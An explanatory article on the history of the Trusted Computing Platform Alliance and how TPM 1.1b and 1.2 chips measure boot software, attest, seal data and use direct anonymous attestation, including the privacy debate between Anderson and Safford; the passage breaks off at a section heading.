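# The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance and the TPM 1.x Specifications

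## Why was the alliance formed in 1999, and why was it replaced in 2003?

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) was an industry group that Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced on 11 October 1999. Its members wrote the first specifications for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component, usually a chip on the motherboard, that holds cryptographic keys and records the software a computer has started. In April 2003 an incorporated body, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), took over the work, and it published version 1.2 of the specification later that year.

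### The cryptography behind the chip

Nearly everything a TPM does is built from a few operations that were already standard in 1999. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the input gives a quite different hash, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same hash, so comparing hashes is enough to tell whether a program has changed. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

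A digital signature uses the key pair the other way round. The holder of the private key computes the signature from the hash of a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced it and that the document hasn't changed. A certificate is a signed statement, issued by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. A nonce is a random number that one party generates for a single exchange. If the other party has to include it in a signed reply, an eavesdropper gains nothing by recording the reply and sending it again later.

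All of this fails if the private key leaks. On an ordinary PC in the 1990s, the key was stored in a file on the disk, where a virus could copy it. A security chip is a small separate processor on the motherboard that stores the key and carries out the private-key operations, so other software can request a signature but cannot read the key. Mainframes had used similar coprocessors for decades, according to *History of the TPM*, the opening chapter of *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0*. For PCs the obstacle was price, so the engineers left out of the chip whatever ordinary software could do instead. This kept the chip cheap but made the specification hard to read.

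### The announcement of October 1999

The five companies gave online trade as their motive in a press release, Business Wire's *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (1999). They cited a forecast by the research firm Forrester that business between companies over the Internet would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003, and argued that buyers and sellers would need more reason to trust the machines at either end. The release names nine kinds of existing security standards and products, among them smart cards and SSL, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, but companies lacked a common set of functions in PC hardware to support those standards. Phil Hester of IBM made the same complaint in Computerworld's coverage of the launch, saying the first problem was "an unknown of what's in the client", meaning the user's PC.

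The alliance planned to cover secure storage, the generation of random numbers for keys, and electronic signatures. It was also looking at ways to check the BIOS (the firmware that starts a PC), the master boot record and the operating system, and to "supply platform integrity information". A smart card could do most of the first group, but checking start-up software was newer. David Farber of the University of Pennsylvania, one of the outside experts the companies quoted in support, had helped to invent it. He had published a design for a secure start-up process with Bill Arbaugh and Jonathan Smith in 1997. In *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003), a security researcher at Cambridge and one of the project's sharpest critics, traces the idea of a trusted bootstrap for modern machines to that paper.

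On privacy, the companies promised that an owner would keep "complete control over information contained by the system". This promise covered data but did not mention control over which software runs or what the machine reports to others. By July 2003, after a year of public criticism, the TCG was making a broader promise that owners and users would stay in full control of the platform itself.

The five founders aimed to have a proposal ready by the second half of 2000 and invited other companies to help write it. Computerworld described the effort as open source, although anyone who wanted to take part first had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Peter Biddle of Microsoft confirmed this requirement and told the magazine that the group was trying to build "a utopian society through a computing platform".

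FIDIS's *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management*, a later account by an EU-funded research network, gives an earlier founding date. It says the same five companies formed the group in January 1999 and opened it to others in October. Both dates can be right if the founders met privately for nine months before going public, which is probably what happened. The earlier date affects how we explain the group's formation. In *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2002) argued that Intel had been planning since the mid-1990s to build such functions into its main processor, that the serial number in its Pentium III was a first step, and that protests against the serial number drove Intel to "seek safety in numbers" by setting up a consortium. The Pentium III went on sale in February 1999. If the five companies were already meeting in January,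 the protests are less likely to have brought them together, though they may well have influenced what the group later said about privacy.

### IBM's earlier chip

IBM's PC security product predated the alliance's specification. According to Network World's *Trusted PCs* (2003), the company assigned a team in 1998 to rethink PC security, and its design became the model for the TCPA specification. The first result was a chip that Atmel made for the PC 300PL desktop in autumn 1999. IBM later sold the chip as part of its Embedded Security Subsystem.

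In a white paper on the product, IBM (1999) described a processor that performed operations in RSA, the most common public-key method, with keys of 512 or 1,024 bits. The chip had little memory, so IBM arranged the keys in four levels. The chip stored the base hardware key pair. Its public key encrypted the private key of the next level, the platform key, so that the private key could be stored safely on the hard disk. The platform key protected each user's key in the same way, and the user's key protected the keys of individual applications. To use an encrypted key, software passed it to the chip, which decrypted it internally. After three wrong passwords, the chip locked temporarily.

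A TPM stores keys in much the same way, so the claim that IBM supplied the model is believable for storage. The claim is weaker for the other half of the TPM's job, recording which software a PC has started. IBM's white paper does not mention such recording, and Tech Monitor, previewing the machines in September 1999, reported that IBM was still only monitoring security before the operating system loads and would have no product that year.

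Tech Monitor also reported that IBM had learned from Intel's trouble over the serial number. IBM took its plans to privacy groups and put no identification number on the PC. Each machine still had a unique hardware key pair, but the user created it with a set-up program after buying the computer. In the alliance's design, by contrast, a TPM's unique key pair, called the endorsement key, normally exists before the computer reaches its owner.

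Security specialists received the chip coolly. The day before the alliance went public, Dawson (1999) complained in *Atmel "security IC"*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that Atmel had given no details of the cryptography. He quoted a local newspaper in which a company spokesman defended keeping the specifications secret by saying that publishing them might help someone break the chip. Cryptographers generally distrust this kind of secrecy because outsiders cannot look for mistakes. A published standard answers that objection, and the alliance's drafters later gave this as a reason for having one.

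### Privacy worries and the road to version 1.1b

The alliance drafted its specifications in private. In April 2000 The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* reported that the alliance had about 70 members, all bound by non-disclosure agreements. It predicted that the alliance's plans would reopen the quarrel over the Pentium III's serial number, which Intel had switched on by default and then, after protests, switched off. An unnamed observer told the site that the scheme sounded like just what the music industry and Hollywood would want. He also asked what would happen to people who compile their own Linux kernel if websites refused to deal with PCs that had been changed in the "wrong" way. No draft was public yet, so this was guesswork, but it anticipated what the later dispute would be about.

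The first public draft came out four months later, in time for the alliance's deadline. The sequence below follows the change history in Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) Main Specification Version 1.1b* (2002).

| Version | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | July 2000 | Members voted to release it publicly, with modifications |
| 0.90 | August 2000 | First public version |
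| 1.0 | January 2001 | Fifth and last listed release candidate, 11 January |
| 1.1 | 31 July 2001 | Vote on release |
| 1.1a | 12 November 2001 | Corrections up to erratum 55 |
| 1.1b | 22 February 2002 | Corrections up to erratum 85 |

The change history has no entry for the finished version 1.0, but *IBM, Industry Group Unveil Secure Platform* (Bekker, 2001) reported its publication on 30 January 2001. By then the alliance had more than a hundred members. In the same article that day, Jim Ward, an IBM architect who would later chair the TCG, suggested that content providers such as Bloomberg might use the chip's reports to make sure that customers did not pass their material on. Ward was presenting as a selling point the use that the anonymous observer had feared.

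Other accounts give slightly different dates. FIDIS puts version 1.1 in August 2001 and 1.1b in May 2002, which may be when readers could first get them. *History of the TPM* dates 1.1b to 2003, the year the TCG republished the text under its own name. The Trusted Computing Group lists the official copy as 332 pages long and dated 22 February 2002. In the foreword, the drafters write that the chip "does not in itself convert a platform into a secure computing environment" and that security experts need a standard so that they can assess the mechanisms.

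### The new rules of April 2003

On 8 April 2003, AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). These were the alliance's founders, except Compaq, which Hewlett-Packard had absorbed, plus AMD, Intel's main rival in PC processors. The TCG took over the existing specifications and invited the alliance's roughly 200 members to join.

*Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reported that most of those members learned the alliance was ending from a mass e-mail on the morning of the announcement, at about the time the press release went out. The TCG stated a few months later that the alliance had acknowledged it as successor. Given the e-mail, that acknowledgement can only have come from the few companies at the top. To join the TCG, members had to pay between $7,500 and $50,000 a year, and many did not. *TCG Update for ISPAB* (Wiseman, 2004),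 a briefing for a US government advisory board, counted 69 TCG members in June 2004, about a third of the alliance's old total.

The voting rules also changed. Ward told ComputerWire, a trade news service, that the alliance's steering committee had needed unanimity, so one or two companies could block a decision, though he said this rarely happened. The TCG would instead decide by a two-thirds majority. In its introductory slides from July, Trusted Computing Group (2003) assigned that vote to the Board of Directors, not to the whole membership as ComputerWire had reported. The technical working groups decided by majority or supermajority.

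The TCG had three classes of member: Promoters, who joined by invitation, Contributors and Adopters. The board consisted of the Promoters and some Contributors whom the members elected. Wiseman's briefing lists nine directors in June 2004, seven from the seven Promoters and two from the fifty Contributors (Seagate and VeriSign). The twelve Adopters had no director. A motion needed six of the nine votes, so six Promoters could pass one without the elected directors, and four directors could block one. Each large company therefore lost the veto it had held in the alliance, while ordinary members gained two seats, too few to block a motion on their own.

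The change in patent rules was probably the more important one for chip makers. Ward told ComputerWire that alliance members only had to disclose patents that bore on the specification. A member could disclose a patent, wait until others had built products, and then demand whatever fee it chose. TCG members had to agree to license such patents to one another on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, the usual arrangement in standards bodies, which allows patent owners to charge a fee but not to refuse a licence. Incorporation gave these duties a formal legal basis. Wiseman told the advisory board that the alliance was not a formal organisation, and the copyright notice in version 1.1b supports this. It names the five founding companies for 2000 and 2001, and a single corporation only for 2003.

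Ward said structural improvements were a large part of the reason for the change, and Fisher reported that the founders also wanted a wider scope. The alliance had concentrated on PCs, while the TCG planned specifications for servers, handheld computers and mobile phones. Its early Contributors included Nokia, Sony and Philips. Merritt (2003), in *New group aims to secure PCs, PDAs, cell phones*, expected the phone specification to take up to two years.

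### Did Microsoft's plans drive the change?

Another explanation for the change involved Palladium, a security system Microsoft was developing, which needed a chip that the existing specification did not describe. Merritt reported that the 1.1 chips did not fit Palladium and that the TCG was defining version 1.2 to work with it. Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager, agreed on both points in ComputerWire's report on the launch, but he denied that the mismatch was a reason for forming the new group. When ComputerWire asked why Microsoft liked 1.2 and not 1.1, and whether this might be why so few companies had adopted the chip, Microsoft and Ward declined to comment. That August, Anderson described Microsoft as "now driving" trusted computing.

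The 1.1 chips were not widely adopted. A marketing director at National Semiconductor, which made them, told Merritt that as far as he knew IBM was about the only company producing PCs with them, although the modules cost only about $5. PC makers had little reason to fit a part that the next Windows might not use. Microsoft, as a founder, did not need extra votes to influence the next version of the TPM specification, because a TPM that Windows ignored would have had a small market.

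That is also the main weakness of the suspicion as an explanation for the reorganisation. Microsoft already had leverage and a veto under the old rules, and the new rules removed the veto. They would have helped Microsoft only if another founder was holding out against version 1.2, and nobody has named one. The timing also weakens the suspicion. Version 1.2 was already in patent review by July 2003, three months after the TCG appeared, so the alliance must still have existed during much of the technical work. The patent policy, by contrast, met a need that every chip and PC maker had, and that would only grow as phone companies joined.

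The official reasons are enough to explain why the companies wanted a corporation with a board and a licensing policy. Microsoft's needs explain much better what went into version 1.2, and perhaps why the founders were in a hurry. When the TCG released the new specification in November 2003, a Microsoft spokesman confirmed to eWeek (*Trusted Computing Encryption Chip Updated*) that it would be the hardware foundation of the system formerly known as Palladium.

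## How does a TPM 1.1b identify itself, report its software and seal data?

Version 1.2 extended the TPM but kept most of version 1.1b's mechanisms, so the 1.1b specification of February 2002 is a good guide to both. A computer with a 1.1b chip can prove to a remote party that it contains a genuine TPM. It can also report which software it has started, and encrypt data so that the chip releases it only after chosen software has started.

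### Roots of trust

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007) defines trust as an expectation that a device will behave in a particular way for a particular purpose, so a trusted device can still do something its owner dislikes.

An outsider forms the expectation by checking evidence, but a few components produce the evidence, and nobody can check those in the same way. The drafters called them roots of trust, and said that misbehaviour in a root "cannot be detected". Version 1.1b has three:

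- The root of trust for measurement is the code that runs first when the computer starts, normally part of the BIOS on a PC. It computes the hash of the next piece of software, and this hash is the measurement.
- The root of trust for storage protects keys and data.
- The root of trust for reporting signs statements about the measurements.

The TPM contains the roots of trust for storage and reporting. The root of trust for measurement runs on the computer's main processor, because what needs measuring differs between a PC, a server and a phone. This is a weak point, because attackers who can rewrite the first code that runs can make it send the TPM the hash of unmodified firmware, and everything the chip later signs will look normal. The Trusted Computing Group requires this code to resist software attacks and the physical attacks listed in the computer's security profile, but outsiders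 have to rely on the manufacturer's claim that it does.

The remaining support software does not need to be trusted in this way. If it fails or becomes malicious, it can stop the TPM from working, but it cannot forge the chip's signatures or read its keys.

### The boot chain and the registers

A TPM only responds to commands. It cannot inspect the computer's memory or stop a program from running, so software has to do the measuring. Each component hashes the next one, sends the hash to the TPM, adds an entry to a log in ordinary storage, and only then hands over control. On a PC, the first code to run measures the rest of the BIOS, the BIOS measures the boot loader (a small program that finds and starts the operating system), and the boot loader measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. A malicious boot loader cannot prevent its own measurement, because its hash is in the TPM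 before its first instruction runs.

The TPM keeps these hashes in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A 1.1b chip has at least 16 of them. Each holds 160 bits, the length of a hash from the SHA-1 function, and starts at zero. Software cannot simply write a value into a PCR. If it could, a rogue program would be able to erase the hash that gave it away and put a harmless one in its place. Storing every hash separately would also have prevented this, but it would have needed an unpredictable amount of memory in a chip that had to be cheap. The TPM_Extend command solves both problems:

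PCR_new = SHA-1(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means joining the two values end to end. The TPM hashes the resulting 320 bits and stores the hash as the register's new value. Any program may send the command without a password, because it can only add to the record. The TPM keeps recording even when its owner has disabled it.

Suppose the BIOS, boot loader and kernel have hashes b, l and k, and all three hashes go into one register. In the table, H is SHA-1 and l* is the hash of an altered boot loader.

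| Step | Normal start | Altered boot loader | Boot loader and kernel in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | P0 = 0 | P0 = 0 | P0 = 0 |
| First measurement | P1 = H(P0 ‖ b) | P1 = H(P0 ‖ b) | P1 = H(P0 ‖ b) |
| Second measurement | P2 = H(P1 ‖ l) | Q2 = H(P1 ‖ l*) | R2 = H(P1 ‖ k) |
| Third measurement | P3 = H(P2 ‖ k) | Q3 = H(Q2 ‖ k) | R3 = H(R2 ‖ l) |

The final values P3, Q3 and R3 all differ. In the middle column the kernel is genuine, but the altered boot loader has already changed the register from P2 to Q2, and every later value depends on that one. Even if the boot loader reported a false measurement of the kernel, or didn't measure it at all, the register would not reach P3. To reach P3, an attacker would have to find a value x for which H(Q2 ‖ x) equals P3. With a sound 160-bit hash function this takes about 2^160 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

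A real start-up has many more steps. *PCR Boot Events*, a documentation page from the open-source networking project strongSwan, shows a log of 136 measurements from a PC running Ubuntu Linux. The PC has a later chip that uses the longer hash SHA-256. Registers 3 and 6 each received only one entry, the same four-byte separator, and both ended with the same value, which begins 3D458CFE. Registers that received nothing, such as 11 and 12, still contained zeros.

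About half of the 136 entries went into register 8, and nearly all of those are individual commands from the boot loader's script. One sets the start-up menu's timeout to ten seconds. Changing it to five would give register 8 a different final value, just as an attack would. The register shows only that something changed, so anyone who wants to know whether the change matters needs the log.

Spreading measurements over several registers helps a little. According to the drafters, fewer registers are harder to interpret, but more registers cost more. On PCs with a traditional BIOS, strongSwan lists register 0 for the BIOS and register 4 for the code that starts the operating system, so a new boot loader leaves register 0 unchanged.

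### The endorsement key

A program could imitate all of this, including the registers. The endorsement key (EK), an RSA key pair of at least 2,048 bits, is meant to let an outsider tell a real TPM from a fake. Each TPM has one EK and belongs to one computer, so the key identifies both the chip and the computer. The TPM usually generates the pair itself, using a command that works only once. A manufacturer may also create the pair outside the TPM and install it, if the process gives the same guarantees.

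The private half of the TPM's endorsement key pair never leaves the chip. The manufacturer, or another body that vouches for the TPM, signs a certificate called the endorsement credential to attest that a genuine TPM holds the private key matching a given public key.

The TPM does not sign its reports with the endorsement key, which the drafters restricted to decryption. If the key signed reports, every website that asked for one would receive the same permanent identifier, and the sites could compare their records, much as people had feared with the Pentium III's serial number. According to Ryan's *Introduction to the TPM 1.2* (2009), the private endorsement key is used only to decrypt the password that a new owner sends to the chip and to decrypt certificates for other keys. The specification treats even the public key as sensitive, to be shown only to parties with a "need to know".

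### Identity keys and the Privacy CA

For signing, the TPM creates substitute keys called attestation identity keys (AIKs), or TPM identities in version 1.1b. A chip can have many of them, so its owner can use one with a bank and another with an employer. Each AIK needs a certificate showing that it belongs to a genuine TPM without revealing which one. A Privacy CA, a certificate authority that the owner chooses, issues this certificate. The Trusted Computing Group describes the exchange as follows.

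1. The owner sends the TPM_MakeIdentity command. The TPM generates a new key pair and uses the new private key to sign a statement. The statement contains the new public key and a hash that covers a label for the identity and the public key of the chosen Privacy CA.
2. Ordinary software on the PC collects this signature, the endorsement credential, and two more credentials that vouch for the computer's construction and design. It encrypts the bundle so that only the chosen Privacy CA can read it.
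3. The Privacy CA checks the credentials, verifies the signature, and confirms that the statement names it and not some other authority. This last check stops an owner from having several authorities certify the same identity.
4. The Privacy CA writes the identity credential and encrypts it with a fresh session key. It then encrypts that session key, together with a hash of the new public key, using the public endorsement key. It sends both packages back.
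5. The owner passes the second package to the TPM with the TPM_ActivateIdentity command. The TPM decrypts it with the private endorsement key and compares the hash with its own identity key. If they match, it outputs the session key, and ordinary software uses that to decrypt the credential.

The last two steps are necessary because, in step 3, the Privacy CA cannot tell whether the new key is inside the TPM that the endorsement credential describes. It can verify only that this TPM is genuine and that the requester holds the new private key.

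Suppose an attacker generates a key in software, copies the endorsement credential from somebody's laptop, and sends both to the Privacy CA. The request passes every check in step 3, but the reply is encrypted to the laptop's endorsement key, so the attacker cannot read it. If the attacker gives the reply to the laptop's TPM, the TPM returns an error instead of the session key, because the hash in the package matches none of that TPM's identity keys.

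The TPM compares only a hash because it lacks the computing power to read the certificate itself. It therefore relies on the Privacy CA to describe the certificate correctly. The drafters acknowledged that the whole process "depends critically on the trustworthiness of the Privacy CA", but they left the CA's procedures outside the specification.

The scheme hides the endorsement key from banks and websites but not from the Privacy CA, which sees it in every request. A Privacy CA that keeps records can therefore link all the identities it has certified for one computer. Ryan points out that anonymity disappears if the Privacy CA colludes with the party receiving the reports, and that the CA could become a bottleneck. An owner can spread identities over several Privacy CAs, but each learns the same endorsement key, so they could link the identities by comparing records. Version 1.2 added direct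 anonymous attestation to remove the dependence on a Privacy CA.

### A full attestation

A computer can use a certified identity key to sign a report of its software and send it to a remote party, a process called remote attestation. For example, a company server might use the report to admit a laptop to the internal network only if the laptop has started approved software.

The server first sends a 160-bit nonce. Software on the laptop passes the nonce to the TPM in the TPM_Quote command, along with a list of the registers to report and the identity key to use. The TPM hashes the current values of those registers together. It then builds a record from its version number, the fixed letters QUOT, the combined hash and the nonce, and signs the record with the identity key. The laptop sends back the signature, the register values, the measurement log and the identity credential.

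The server first checks the two signatures and the nonce. The Privacy CA's signature on the credential shows that the identity key belongs to a genuine TPM. The signature on the record shows that this TPM reported the register values, and the nonce shows that the report is new, not one recorded before the laptop was infected. The server then repeats the extend calculation for every entry in the log, starting from zero, to see whether the results match the reported values. Finally, it compares each entry with a list of expected hashes, which the drafters called validation data.

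Both of the last two steps are needed to catch the altered boot loader from the table. If the laptop sends an accurate log, the calculation gives Q3, which matches the signed value, but the list of approved software doesn't contain l*. If malware edits the log to show l instead, every entry is on the list, but the calculation gives P3, not the Q3 that the TPM signed. Because this mismatch reveals the edit, the log can be kept in an ordinary, unprotected file.

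Malware might also try to write its own record, with the letters QUOT and the value P3, and ask the TPM to sign it as an ordinary document. This fails because the TPM uses identity keys to sign only data it has produced itself. To sign a document with an identity key, a program has to put the document's hash in place of the nonce. The signature then also covers the record of which software the computer had started at the time.

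An approved hash shows the server only that the laptop loaded a particular version of a program. If that version has a flaw, every copy has the same hash and the same flaw. An attacker who exploits the flaw after start-up changes the program in memory, but the register still contains the measurement of the file taken before it ran. The laptop then reports approved measurements while under the attacker's control. A fresh nonce does not help, because it proves only that the signature is recent, not that the measurements are.

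Maintaining the list of expected values is also a practical burden. Somebody has to collect the hashes of every acceptable BIOS, boot loader and kernel, and update the list with every patch. The log is supposed to explain unfamiliar values, but the Dasharo firmware project, in its documentation on current TPMs, warns that the log is rarely enough for this because of limitations in its format. A company that buys one model of laptop and controls the updates can manage such a list, but it would be much harder for a public website whose visitors use thousands of different configurations.

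### The storage root key and sealed storage

The TPM can also use its measurements locally to withhold data. This relies on the storage root key (SRK), a 2,048-bit RSA pair that the TPM generates when someone first takes ownership. The private half stays in the chip, at the top of a tree in which each parent key protects the keys below it, as in IBM's earlier product. The encrypted keys, which the drafters called blobs, are stored on the hard disk, so a small chip can protect as many keys as the disk can hold.

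Some keys are migratable, meaning their owner can move them to another TPM, for example when replacing a computer. Others can never leave the chip unencrypted. A migratable key cannot be the parent of a non-migratable one, because anyone who moved the parent could decrypt the child elsewhere.

The TPM_Seal command encrypts data under a non-migratable key and sets a condition for the data's release. The caller selects registers and supplies a hash of the values they must have when the data is decrypted. The TPM adds its own secret random number, tpmProof, which it later uses to recognise the blob. The data has to fit into a single RSA operation, so it must be shorter than 256 bytes. This limit rules out most documents but leaves enough room for a disk encryption key.

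Suppose a laptop's boot loader needs such a disk key to read the kernel. In a normal start, the register contains P2 at that point, so the owner seals the disk key to P2. Each time the laptop starts, the boot loader sends the blob to the TPM with the TPM_Unseal command. The TPM decrypts the blob internally, checks for tpmProof and for signs of tampering, checks the passwords for the blob and its parent key, and compares the required register value with the current one. If every check passes, the TPM returns the disk key to the boot loader.

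A thief now replaces the boot loader with a version that copies the disk key to a USB stick. The BIOS measures the new version before running it, the register changes to Q2, and TPM_Unseal returns an error. Moving the disk to another computer also fails, since that computer's TPM has neither the right storage key nor the right tpmProof. The thief can still start the laptop without modifying it. If the owner chose a blank password, which the specification allows, the TPM will then release the disk key, and only the operating system's login screen protects the data.

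Once the boot loader has the disk key, it measures the kernel, which changes the register from P2 to P3. Nothing can return the register to P2 until the next restart, so no later program can unseal the key before then. But the key is now in the computer's main memory, where the TPM can't protect it.

A legitimate update to the boot loader has the same effect as the thief's version. The specification lets the caller name a future value, so an updater can calculate the new P2 and seal the disk key to it before restarting. If the updater doesn't do this, the owner needs a spare copy of the disk key. Sealing to fewer registers makes this problem rarer, but it removes protection for whatever the omitted registers record.

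TPM_Seal also stores the register values from the time of sealing, and TPM_Unseal returns them with the data. This helps detect a different attack, in which a rogue operating system seals its own key and swaps in its own list of authorised users. The genuine system could unseal that key, since any software may seal data for any other, but it can tell from the earlier values that unfamiliar software created the blob.

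In the laptop example the owner sets the condition, but the Trusted Computing Group also describes a remote party setting it. After a successful attestation, that party can ask for a key that works only when the registers hold values it has approved. The TPM signs a statement that the key's private half cannot leave the chip and that the key is bound to those values. The remote party then encrypts its data to that key. An employer could protect customer records on staff laptops this way, and a film company could restrict a film to players that prevent copying.

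## What did critics object to, and what did TPM 1.2 change?

Anderson thought the chip existed for uses like the film company's. On 20 June 2002 he presented a paper in Toulouse that criticised the alliance's plans as anticompetitive. Six days later he posted *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), which he had expanded a good deal by August 2003. David Safford, an IBM researcher, wrote a detailed reply in October 2002. Version 1.2 of the specification followed a year later and addressed some of the complaints about privacy and owner control.

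### Anderson's case against the chip

Anderson's main question was "security for whom?" If a program can prove to its publisher that nobody has modified it, the publisher can rely on it to enforce terms against the person using the PC. In the 2003 version, Anderson wrote that this would "transfer the ultimate control of your PC" to whoever wrote its software.

In Anderson's example, a Disney server would send a film only to a PC running an approved media player. The player would get its rules from a server that the software company controls, so the company could change them after the sale, perhaps to charge a dollar per viewing. He also worried that a court could order the company to use such a server to find or delete a banned document on every PC it could reach.

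Anderson expected Microsoft to gain more from making it expensive for customers to leave than from reducing piracy. A law firm that wants to move from Microsoft Office to a rival can convert its files, but if a thousand clients have sent it protected documents, it first needs permission from each client. According to Anderson, economists who had studied the industry valued a software company at roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch, so raising that cost would make the company more valuable.

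Anderson saw a different threat to free software. The General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, allows anyone to modify a program and pass it on, as long as they include the source code. Anderson expected a company to obtain a certificate for a particular version of Linux. Other people could still edit the source code, but their versions would have no certificate, so services that required one would reject them. Volunteers would then have less reason to contribute.

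Anderson accepted that owners could switch the chip off. He compared doing so to moving from Windows to Linux, where "you may have more freedom, but end up having less choice". In 2003 he wrote that by 2008 the costs of switching it off might be "simply intolerable".

### Palladium

Much of this required more than a TPM. In June 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), a plan for a small protected system alongside ordinary Windows. *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) listed the hardware it needed: a security chip, a new privilege level in the processor, changes to isolate part of the memory, and protected connections to the keyboard and screen. A small kernel called the nexus would use this hardware to keep each protected program's data away from all other software.

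On a PC with only a 1.1b chip, the film key ends up in main memory after the TPM releases it. A user with administrator rights can copy it from there with a debugging tool, unless the approved operating system prevents this. Palladium's isolated memory was meant to prevent such copying.

Safford insisted that the alliance's chip and Palladium were separate projects, and in October 2002 it was unclear whether Palladium would use the chip. By April 2003 Microsoft was telling ComputerWire that it hoped to use a version 1.2 TPM. Anderson had predicted this connection from the start.

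### Safford's reply and Arbaugh's suggestions

Safford was writing for himself, not IBM, and had tested his claims on a PC with the chip, running both Windows and Linux. In June, Anderson had written that the chip "takes charge" when a PC starts, checking and then executing each piece of software. Safford answered that the chip only receives requests and returns responses, and that it executes nothing and cannot block anything.

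A later version of Anderson's text, which Safford quotes, said the chip checked hardware against an approved list and software against a list of revoked serial numbers. Safford replied that neither list existed in the specifications or in any product, and that nobody certified code for the chip. Owners could disable the chip in the BIOS or, on IBM's machines, unplug it. Safford thought copy protection was "stupid", but he compared blaming the chip for it to banning encryption because terrorists use it. He added that the chip was poorly suited to copy protection because it had little defense against physical attack by the PC's owner.

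Anderson's August 2003 version calls the chip a "passive monitoring component" and assigns the two lists to Palladium's nexus. He presented this as a change from an earlier design, but it was a correction, because the TPM in version 1.1b was already passive in February 2002, four months before he posted his first version.

William Arbaugh, a co-author of the 1997 paper on secure start-up, took a middle position. He wanted to keep the chip but give owners more control over it. Safford, who found his criticism the most reasonable, quotes five suggestions:

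| Arbaugh's suggestion | Safford's answer |
|---|---|
| Let owners load their own trusted root certificates | The chip loads no certificates, and replacing the endorsement key would make no sense, because the manufacturer can vouch only for the original |
| Let owners disable the TPM completely | They already can, apart from a few harmless commands |
| Allow complete privacy | Owners can turn off the endorsement key, or use a different Privacy CA for each identity |
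| Work with the open-source community | Agreed: the basic code already ran on Linux, and IBM was preparing to release it under the GPL |
| Hold a technical workshop | A good idea, since the specification is hard to understand |

### Who was right about version 1.1b?

Safford was right that a 1.1b TPM is passive and that its owner can switch it off. However, his reply does not answer Anderson's objection, because a film company can impose its terms without a list in the chip.

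The company can encrypt its film key to a key in the user's TPM that works only while the registers match the approved player. The user has consented to every step but never sees the film key. The company keeps the list of approved hashes on its server.

The same distinction applies to free software. A modified Linux kernel can use the chip to seal its own data without being certified first. But a bank or film shop that accepts only certain hashes will reject it, as Anderson feared.

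The user's consent means less when there are no good alternatives. On a company laptop, the employer normally holds the TPM owner's password, so the person using the machine may have no say. At home, people can refuse, but they then lose access to any services that require attestation. Anderson's argument therefore depends on his forecast that many attractive services would require it, which Safford did not address.

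### Direct anonymous attestation

Version 1.2 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 1 Design Principles* (revision 62, 2 October 2003) added direct anonymous attestation (DAA), a protocol by the cryptographers Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen. DAA was the version's most ambitious addition. It removes the need for a Privacy CA, which could link all of a computer's identities.

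With direct anonymous attestation (DAA), a computer shows its endorsement key once, to an issuer such as the manufacturer, and receives a credential. It can then prove to anyone else that it has the credential without revealing which computer it is.

1. The TPM contains a random number that never leaves the chip. From this number, the issuer's public key and a counter, it computes a secret f of 208 bits.
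2. The TPM sends the issuer a value U = R0^f0 · R1^f1 · S0^u0 · S1^u1 mod n. Here f0 and f1 are the two halves of f, u0 and u1 are random numbers that hide them, and the other values belong to the issuer's public key. "Mod n" means the remainder after division by n.
3. The issuer encrypts a nonce with the TPM's public endorsement key. The TPM decrypts it and returns a hash that combines the nonce with U. This convinces the issuer that U came from that genuine TPM.
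4. The TPM proves that it knows the f inside U, and the issuer signs U. The computer can convert this signature into a credential on f itself, although the issuer has never seen f.
5. When a verifier later asks for an attestation, the computer sends a pseudonym N = ζ^f mod Γ, where ζ and Γ are public numbers. With it goes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the computer has the issuer's credential on some secret f, and that N was computed from the same f.

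The part of the proof that concerns N shows how this is possible. The TPM picks a random number r and computes E = ζ^r. A hash of E, the verifier's nonce and the other data then gives a number c, and the TPM replies with s = r + c·f. The verifier checks, again mod Γ, that

ζ^s = E · N^c

This holds for an honest TPM because ζ^(r + c·f) = ζ^r · (ζ^f)^c. The reply s doesn't reveal f, because the random r masks it. Someone who doesn't know f would have to choose E before learning c, and could then find a correct s only by luck. The proof for the credential is similar but has more exponents.

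The TPM can use this procedure to sign the public half of an attestation identity key. It then uses the key to sign reports of the registers, as in version 1.1b, but no Privacy CA has to certify the key.

How the computer chooses ζ determines whether anyone can link its pseudonyms. If it picks a new random ζ for each signature, the pseudonym N also changes, and even the same verifier cannot tell that two signatures came from one computer. If it computes ζ from a name for the verifier, called a basename, N is the same on every visit. A website can then recognise a returning computer and ban it for abuse, but another website with a different basename sees a different N.

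DAA also provides a check for stolen keys. If an attacker extracts f from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can add it to a list. For each signature, they compute ζ^f for every f on the list and reject the signature if any result equals N. The check works even when ζ is random, but it cannot detect a stolen f that the thief keeps private.

Changing the counter value in step 1 gives a new f, so the buyer of a second-hand computer can break the link with its previous owner. A banned user could return in the same way, so the issuer decides which counter values to accept. The protocol is slow on a cheap chip. The drafters expected joining to take several seconds and split it into stages so that the TPM could do other work in between.

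### A flaw in the protocol

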